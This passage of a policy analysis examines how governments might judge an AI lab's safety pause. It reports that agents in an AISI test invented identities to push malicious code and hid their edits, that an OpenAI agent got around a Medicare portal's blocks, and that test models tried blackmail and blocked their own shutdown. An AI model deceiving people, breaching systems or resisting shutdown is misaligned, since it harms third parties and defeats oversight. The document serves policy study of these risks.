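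Other Republicans remain interested. Ted Cruz of Texas, the departing chairman of the Commerce Committee, hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on the China committee, will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to draw on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. A lab that paused after an incident could brief the caucus within days, long before a formal hearing.

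### What Congress could do for a lab that pauses

Congress's quickest tool is public questioning. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call defence officials to testify and demand the documents behind a cancelled contract. The four House members who asked Howard Lutnick in June for the evaluations behind his order against Anthropic could not compel him to provide them, but a committee chair can issue a subpoena. An official who expects to explain a decision under oath may be more careful about punishing a lab, or may just record a different reason for doing so.

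Congress could also use a spending bill to protect companies that pause training for safety reasons, for example by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on ending a company's contract because of such a pause. Trump needs spending bills to keep the government running, and they need votes from both parties. Congress could also narrow the supply-chain risk law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March. None of the bills in the table above contains such protections.

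Such a protection would be easier to pass for a pause in training than for the withdrawal of a model in service, because few members of either party would force the Pentagon to keep paying for a tool its analysts could no longer use. Motive would be hard to prove in either case. An official could cite price, performance or a dispute over terms of use, and a court or committee would have to decide whether the pause was the real reason.

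Any help Congress gives a pause is most likely to be indirect. Members of both parties want to attach tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips to the defence act for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not finished in early December. Reports linking Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy strengthened the effort, and the leaders of both parties in the House support it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a proposal from the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Jim Banks, both members of the Armed Services Committee, to give Congress more say over changes to export rules, which the Commerce Department can now loosen by itself. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of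 the measures passing at up to 65%.

Chip controls would make a pause easier to defend if they slowed Chinese developers. But supporters of the controls mostly want to preserve the American lead, and may not want a company to use it to make time for safety work.

Congress cannot make officials trust a lab or choose its products for new work. It cannot commit China to a matching stop, since the president conducts negotiations, and it cannot replace the customers or investors that a lab loses. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, while a spending bill takes months, so any protection would have to be in law before the lab stopped.

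## Have other governments treated loss of control as a security threat?

American officials who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 cited competition with other countries, above all China. Britain, Australia and Canada have much less of a lead in frontier models to protect, so their officials might find it easier to see an escaped agent as a danger, and some have. The head of Britain's security service was already talking in 2025 about AI that evades human control, and Australia's prime minister complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive about a break-in by one of the company's agents. But no official in these three countries is known to have asked a lab to stop training a model, using it internally or releasing it. China is competing for the lead, and its president says AI must always stay under human control.

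### Britain

Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave his annual public speech on threats, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, on 16 October 2025. He raised AI last, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He first described how terrorists and hostile states use AI, and how MI5 uses it to search images and messages. He then said MI5 also needed to consider future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025).

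He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself a tech optimist on the whole. AI might never "mean" harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He concluded that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI) should be thinking deeply about the problem. He only partly treated loss of control as a security threat, because he saw a possible danger to the country but had no particular finding in mind and did not suggest that stopping any work would reduce it.

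He was blunter in his next speech, on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said that, beyond human misuse, AI itself posed risks that specialists call the alignment problem. He said people have never faced an actor that can out-think them, and that the question deserved the attention it was getting, "including in MI5". Among possible human misuses of AI, he gave the greatest weight to biological weapons.

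McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. The Egyptian outlet El Balad, summarising a Politico report, says that the centre will bring together several bodies, including AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, to separate hype from real danger, and that ministers will decide how to respond. But Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that McCallum also wanted Britain to keep its "capability edge" over those who mean it harm, so a security chief can take loss of control seriously and still want better AI than his opponents have.

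Between the two speeches, agents exceeded their instructions during tests by AISI, a British government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. AISI ran seven models through the ranges 122 times. It gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

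In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

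In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

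The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs a faulty prompt led an agent to believe that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes that no agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. The test is good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but not of how often ordinary users would see it.

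Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. This was a government body pausing its internal use, although AISI did not say for how long. It then began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and checking past tests for similar behaviour. This puts Britain at the second degree on the scale of official welcome, which is using the time, though it paused only its own testing.

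AISI advised organisations to follow basic security practice and take care with outside code, but did not call on Anthropic or OpenAI to stop anything. It also wrote that capable agents in a research setting could cause harm before any release. Restricting release, as Washington did in June, would not reduce that danger. An official who accepted AISI's account would have a reason to support pausing internal use until monitoring improved.

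### Australia

The internal OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health website, mentioned earlier, had been asked to look up public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, where it got around the portal's blocks and retrieved both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

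Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament in November. Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which is probably the same moment in American time.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
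| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are told | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore caused at least 29 days of avoidable delay between documenting the breach and reporting it, and the government added another nine before the prime minister's office knew. Officials had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

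The emails show that security staff at first treated the breach as an ordinary software flaw and rated its impact "low". On 19 September a ministerial aide asked whether they had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that they had not, because they had been concentrating on the cyber side. The aide wanted the institute briefed early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Nobody in the published messages seems to have asked why the agent had ignored a refusal, which was the part of the incident relevant to loss of control.

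Ministers were more alarmed in public, at least about the company's conduct. Albanese told reporters he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor". The government set up a task force to review the incident, with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helping with the forensic investigation. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the task force would consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate to deal with AI.

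On 6 October Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The inquiry's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during tests and would report incidents without waiting until it fully understood them. It had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

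The Australian government planned AI safety legislation for 2027 and was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. No minister or committee member is known to have asked OpenAI to halt its work or to have commented on the pause in training and internal use that OpenAI had ended five days before the hearing. Officials are known to have shut down only their own portal. This amounts to tolerance, the lowest degree on the scale, and they may not have thought about the pause at all.

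Australia also had reasons to respond mildly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the government wants American AI companies to invest in research and development there. Australia also could not easily have enforced a stop to training in the United States. A government with little stake in leading AI development may find it easier to be alarmed by the technology, but it also has less power over the companies developing it.

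### Canada

The most explicit support for a stop comes from a Canadian document, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), which does not represent the government's position. It presents the results of a workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 by the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, researchers and people from the AI industry.

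They built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier.

| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Little better than today and easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious precipice | Very capable, but short of human level in some key abilities | Dependence on AI and gradual loss of human influence |
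| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction or disempowerment |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought it unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, and included the two scenarios that assume control partly to show what could go wrong even then. This weakens a common argument for racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would own a decisive weapon. That country may not be able to control it, and even if control proves possible, two rivals with superintelligence could still blunder into a catastrophic war.

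Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend preventing anyone in the world from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also want governments to be able to slow or pause such development, coordinating internationally so that every country complies. In a footnote, they suggest that deliberately stopping short of human-level AI would be hard to sustain but could still bring great prosperity, because countries would keep using the systems they already had. They also recommend faster adoption of reliable AI and fewer regulatory obstacles to it.

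The workshop report comes close to asking for a pause in training, but the Canadian government has gone no further than the US State Department did when it paid for the Gladstone report. Canadian officials helped to host the discussion, and the final contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations. The workshop's rules also prevent anyone from attributing remarks, so readers cannot tell whether the intelligence officials supported a ban, opposed it or said nothing. The workshop report is not wholly independent of the Gladstone report either, because it cites work on a superintelligence project by the same people.

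### China and the incident channel

China's best-known statement on control in this period came from President Xi Jinping, who said at the White House on 24 September 2026 that both countries had a responsibility to ensure AI "is always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Before the summit, President Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's statement is compatible with that position, since he did not call for slower development. He also mentioned no actual incident, so he was stating a principle rather than responding to a specific finding.

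The two governments' texts on the dialogue and incident channel agreed at the summit are nearly identical except for the name. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for AI in general, but the Chinese text did not use it.

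The Chinese Commerce Ministry described the first AI dialogue, held shortly before the summit, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side. Trade and finance officials are handling the subject, at least in public, and the defence and intelligence agencies of either country may have had little part in it.

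Bessent has gone further than Xi in describing the danger. Before the summit, he said the two sides had discussed AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. On 10 November he said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He added that the two countries would keep competing for the lead, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*. Three days later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged more cooperation on AI but objected to defining security too broadly. He may have been thinking of American export controls on chips.

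No Chinese official is known to have taken a position on any lab's pause, so it is unclear where China belongs on the scale. A Chinese endorsement would persuade few people in Washington anyway, because a country that is behind benefits when the leader stops.

### What a credible Chinese threat reading would change

Jay Clayton objected that other countries would keep going during a pause. That objection would be much weaker if Chinese officials judged a finding dangerous enough to stop their own labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs are twelve months ahead and are considering a six-month pause in training. The lead shrinks to six months if China carries on and stays at twelve if China also stops. An official who sees a 10% chance of a matching stop expects to lose 5.4 months of the lead, while one who sees a 60% chance expects to lose 2.4. The finding is equally alarming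 to both, but the second official has much less reason to see a pause as a lost advantage.

A Chinese government report that a Chinese model had escaped its operators could also serve as independent evidence of the danger. American security professionals often suspect labs of exaggerating, but the Chinese government has no interest in making an American company look responsible. Some officials would see such a report as a reason not to pause. They could argue that an uncontrolled Chinese agent might attack American networks, and that the United States needed better models to defend itself.

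China's claim to see loss of control as a threat would be credible only if Beijing made some sacrifice to act on it. Xi's sentence about human control required none. Reporting an embarrassing failure at a Chinese lab would be stronger evidence, and stopping a training run in a way that outsiders could check would be stronger still. The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention gives American agencies a reason to insist on such checks. No public evidence shows that a Chinese security agency has recommended stopping a model because its operators had lost control of it, or that China has used the channel to report an incident.

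The channel may be hard to operate. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. OpenAI also took 83 days to report the breach to the government of an American ally.

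Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the think tank that surveyed security professionals, argued for building a habit of talking before an emergency. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

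## Which findings would agencies read as threats rather than lost advantage?

Just as Washington and Beijing have set no public threshold for incident alerts, no American agency is known to have published a standard for judging a lab's reason to pause. The cases of 2026, together with crisis exercises that RAND has run with current and former officials, suggest five questions that an official would ask about a triggering finding:

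- Does the danger reach the country, or only the lab?
- Can the agency check the finding?
- Would stopping reduce the danger?
- Do rivals already have the same capability?
- Is the pause short compared with the American lead?

A lab has the best case for a pause when the answer to the question about rivals is no and the answer to every other question is yes.

### Applying the questions

The amount of damage does not determine whether a danger reaches the country. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, rebuked Anthropic over a trivial incident on a government visa site. A lab that reports only that a model misled the lab's engineers has described a problem at a company, not a threat to the country.

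Checking a finding may be the hardest step for an agency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised an imaginary president. The players first read that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI at human level across most mental tasks. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. The players realised they had to judge whether the technical claims behind both reports were true. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage.

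An official's response can also depend on what caused an incident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run four times, in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and they thought the country could not do both.

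The players also listed steps they would take regardless of who was to blame, including isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. That would halt whatever was running there, so these players were ready to force a stop before deciding who was responsible. However, the imagined attack was far worse than any AI incident of 2026.

Rivals' capabilities matter most when the danger is misuse, since a user whom one lab turns away can try another model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing. But it was far behind the leading American models, so those models would still give an attacker more help. Rivals matter much less when the danger is an agent escaping control, because similar agents in China do nothing to keep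 an American one out of a government website.

### Eight possible findings

The table below gives the likely answers to four of the questions. How long the pause may last depends on the size of the American lead, which needs a separate calculation.

| Finding | Danger to the country? | Can the agency check it? | Would stopping reduce it? | Do rivals have the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift without adequate safeguards | Yes | Partly, since laboratory trials take months | Yes, unless an open model gives the same help | Needs a test against open models |
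| Cyber-attack ability | Yes | Yes, with the government's own benchmark | For some months | Chinese open models are months behind |
| Jailbreak open to foreign users | Yes, if it unlocks much | Yes, quickly | Yes, by cutting off access | Disputed in June 2026 |
| Stolen weights or a spy in the lab | Yes | Yes, by investigating | Only for models not yet built | The thief soon would |
| Agents intruding on government systems | Yes, though the harm so far is small | Yes, once someone reports it | Yes, if the lab stops the runs responsible | Makes little difference |
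| Deception seen only in internal tests | Not yet | Only with the lab's help | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Sabotage hidden in a model the military uses | Yes | With difficulty | Yes, by withdrawing the model | Makes little difference |
| Sharp speed-up of AI research by AI | Possibly, and on a huge scale | Poorly, since the evidence is inside the lab | Yes, if other countries also stop | Unknown |

The next table gives the verdicts based on these answers. "Recorded" means officials have reacted to a finding of that kind. The other verdicts are inferences from the agencies' missions and statements.

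| Finding | Likely reading | Stop it would support | Basis | Most likely to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | Threat | Holding back release | Inference | Energy Department, which wants strong models for science |
| Cyber-attack ability | Threat in foreign hands, asset in American hands | Limited release | Recorded: GPT-5.6 | National Security Agency, which could use the ability |
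| Jailbreak open to foreign users | Threat | Cutting off access | Recorded: the June directive | The government's AI testing centre |
| Stolen weights or a spy | Lost advantage | Little beyond tighter security | Recorded for a spy, inference for weights | FBI, which may want the lab secured first |
| Agents on government systems | Threat | A short halt to the tests responsible | Recorded: the visa forms | The agencies whose sites the agents visited |
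| Deception in internal tests | Lost advantage | Probably none | Inference | The testing centre |
| Sabotage in a military model | Threat | Withdrawing that model | Inference | Intelligence agencies that rely on the same model |
| Speed-up of AI research | Lost advantage | One that China matches | Inference | The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee |

The last column is also mostly inference, though two entries have some evidence. Anthropic says the testing centre thought well of Fable 5's safeguards, and the agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents visited played down the visits.

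The conclusion about biology applies only to a narrow stop. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Participants disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning. Officials could therefore agree that a finding is a threat and still put their money and attention elsewhere, even during a pandemic.

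Deception in a laboratory test and sabotage in a military model could come from the same flaw, but officials would probably treat them very differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein treats the test results as a security crisis already. His examples include an Anthropic model that tried to blackmail its developer when told it would be shut down, and an OpenAI model that wrote code to block its own shutdown. A sceptical official could answer that the testers had invented the situations and nobody was hurt. Goldstein expected the political deadlock in Washington to last for years.

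The official would have more trouble with that answer if the flaw were in a system analysts used every day, because that system would fail NSPM-11's requirement that it be controllable. A lab that found deception in a new model could greatly strengthen its case by showing that the same training method had produced a model already in service.

Even if agencies read a finding as a threat, that might not protect the lab. Under NSPM-11, a lab that suspected sabotage would have to tell the Pentagon before switching off a model in military use. The Pentagon might then agree with the finding, withdraw the model and buy from a rival. The backlash thesis predicts the same outcome, but in this case officials would act because they believed the lab and no longer trusted its product.

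### Espionage at the labs

In October 2026 senior officials treated a suspected spying case as a reason to win the AI race. On 30 September OpenAI had found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer who worked for the company on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for, so the case may have nothing to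 do with a foreign government.

Jay Clayton said in the Justice Department's statement that the case "underscores why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. Three days later he told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, Timothy Frudd reported for The Epoch Times.

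A pause would not have helped much in this case. The engineer allegedly installed the device on about 28 September, when OpenAI had already halted training and tool use with its most capable models. Executives kept meeting, so a listener in that room could still have learned their plans. OpenAI also said its own AI models helped trace the device, which an official could cite as a reason to keep capable models running.

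Theft of technical secrets is a different problem, because delaying the next model would at least delay the moment when someone could steal it. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. An official who accepted the Harris brothers' argument that labs are insecure could support a pause in training while a lab improved its security, but would probably want to resume as soon as that work was done, whatever the state of safety research.

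Foreign companies can also copy a model without stealing its files, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, according to Goldstein, Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. Withdrawing a model from the public would stop this kind of distillation, but so would finding and closing the accounts, and American customers could then keep using the model.

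### How long could a pause last?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured how quickly Chinese developers' models catch up in hacking ability. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks to attack. It then found the American closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

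GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

If the lead is four to seven months, every American lab stops training at once, and Chinese labs continue at the same speed, each month of pause shortens the lead by one month. The figures in the last column of the table are instead based on the assumption that a third of Chinese labs' progress comes from copying American models, and that this third stops when the American models stop improving.

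| Length of pause | Lead left if Chinese labs keep their speed | Lead left if they slow by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.5 to 6.5 months | About 3.7 to 6.7 months |
| Three months | 1 to 4 months | 2 to 5 months |
| One year | None; China is 5 to 8 months ahead | None; China is 1 to 4 months ahead |

A two-week pause uses 7% to 13% of the lead, and OpenAI's eleven days would have used 5% to 9% if the whole industry had stopped. An official could easily accept that loss in exchange for a real security improvement. A three-month pause uses 43% to 75% if Chinese labs keep their speed, so the official would need a serious finding and a clear plan for the time. A one-year pause gives up the lead under either assumption, and someone who cares mainly about the race would accept it only if China stopped for as long.

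Several other assumptions matter:

- All American labs stop together. If only one stops, the country loses at most the distance between that lab and the next American one. As long as several American labs are close to the front, a single lab's long pause would do far more damage to its own business than to the national lead.
- Training resumes immediately, with no loss of staff, momentum or investment. A longer pause makes this less likely.
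- The gap is the same for all abilities. AISI warns that its figures cover only cyber tasks. An earlier estimate in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on outside data, put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, which is similar.
- Published models show how far ahead each country is. Both American and Chinese labs may have better models that they have not released, and intelligence agencies may have estimates that they keep secret.

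The lead could also be longer than the table assumes. In April 2026 two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 matched older models, so nobody yet knew how long Chinese labs would take to match these two. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the American leaders, which suggests that the April jump widened the lead somewhat. If the true lead were twelve months, a three-month pause would use up only a quarter of it.

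A pause in release works differently, because the lab can keep training and the country keeps its technical lead. But defenders may get less time with the model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, during which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. If a lab holds a model back from everyone for three months and Chinese developers still reach the same ability on the same date, defenders have the model for one to four months before an open model matches it, instead of four to seven. Giving the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids most of that loss.

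The calculation no longer holds if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose, in an extreme case, that a Chinese lab starts to progress ten times as fast while every American lab is paused. A lead of four to seven months would disappear in about 12 to 21 days. Security officials who believed this was possible would probably resist even a short pause. They would also have the most reason to want one, because a lab moving that fast would have little time to notice a problem.

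### Three arguments from security thinkers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues on security grounds against relying on voluntary pauses. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. They consider a plan under which countries halt when a model shows hazardous abilities such as hacking or acting autonomously. They argue that militaries want these abilities, so no government would expect its rival to stop. They add that a treaty would not help, because neither side could verify that the other was keeping it.

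This fits how officials treated cyber ability in 2026, when they limited who could use the strongest models and then ensured that federal agencies were among the users. It fits biology less well, since the United States has renounced biological weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue that all states have an interest in keeping AI that could help make such weapons away from terrorists. The objection also concerns national pauses. A lab that stops for two weeks to repair its test environment does not need China to do the same, and the pauses of 2026 went ahead without such an agreement.

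Hendrycks and colleagues are far more worried about a fully automated cycle of AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. In their illustration, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if people started such a process at full speed, but they expect governments to be tempted because the winner might dominate its rivals for years.

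They fear that competition could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control, whereas Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb was three in a million. The IST survey gives this fear limited support, since more respondents wanted the chance of catastrophe below 1% than would accept a double-digit one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. A security official could therefore support a pause before fully automated AI research without trusting China, on the grounds that pressing ahead would invite an attack.

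No American official is known to have slowed a lab in 2026 for fear of Chinese sabotage, so this reason for restraint remains theoretical. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper, accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides but objects that it risks military escalation. If labs became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Better lab security, which almost every official wants, would therefore weaken the form of deterrence least likely to start a war.

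RAND's best-known contribution sorts the dangers instead of proposing a plan. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee the argument of a February 2025 paper that he had written with Joel Predd. He asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He named five problems that such AI could create:

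- a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back;
- a broad shift in the balance of power;
- weapons knowledge in the hands of non-experts;
- AI systems that act on their own in the world;
- instability caused by the race itself.

An official worried about a wonder weapon will fear losing even a few weeks, while one worried about non-experts or independent AI systems has reason to want a dangerous model held back. A single lab announcement could raise all these worries at once. Mitre does not rank these worries, so his list is more useful to predict disagreements among officials than to resolve them.

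His point about the balance of power weakens the lost-advantage reading. He told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If that is true of AI, the Pentagon would lose fairly little from a pause in training, because soldiers can spend the time learning to use the models they already have. It would lose a great deal if the wonder weapon is real. The players in the Two Moonshots exercise divided in much the same way. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even if that meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

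Other researchers at RAND have since described competition in AI as five races, including one to manage large-scale risk. They argue that AI's value to a country is its benefits minus the losses from accidents and misuse. An official who accepted this could count a well-used pause as progress in the race to manage risk, even if the country lost some ground in another.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, wants stronger federal oversight but criticizes labs that warn of disaster. She was previously deputy director of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), she argues that companies describe escaped agents as if they were natural events. She points out that in the Hugging Face case, people had lowered the model's safety limits for the test,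 designed the closed environment, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. She compares AI executives to Chicken Little, who thinks the sky is falling when an acorn hits him, and says they are also making the acorns.

Siskind's argument makes it easy for a hawk to see an escaped agent as a threat, because the hawk doesn't have to believe that machines have goals of their own. If a breakout comes from poor engineering, a company that pauses to fix the problem is doing what it should have done earlier, and officials would expect it to hurry. The Super Intelligence Force took nearly this attitude to Anthropic two months later.

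Her explanation works less well for unknown flaws, such as the one in Brotli that became known during OpenAI's September pause. The company had chosen to run the test, but it could not have reviewed a flaw that no one had found. She also wrote on 7 August, before the longest pauses, when it was still fair to complain that OpenAI had taken little responsibility.

### Takeover or a faster race

A lab that convinces officials of a threat may get a response it did not want. Clayton cited the recording device as a reason to win the race. In the Two Moonshots exercise, players who had just heard an American lab claim to have reached AGI often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and they identified ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who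 put safety first were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

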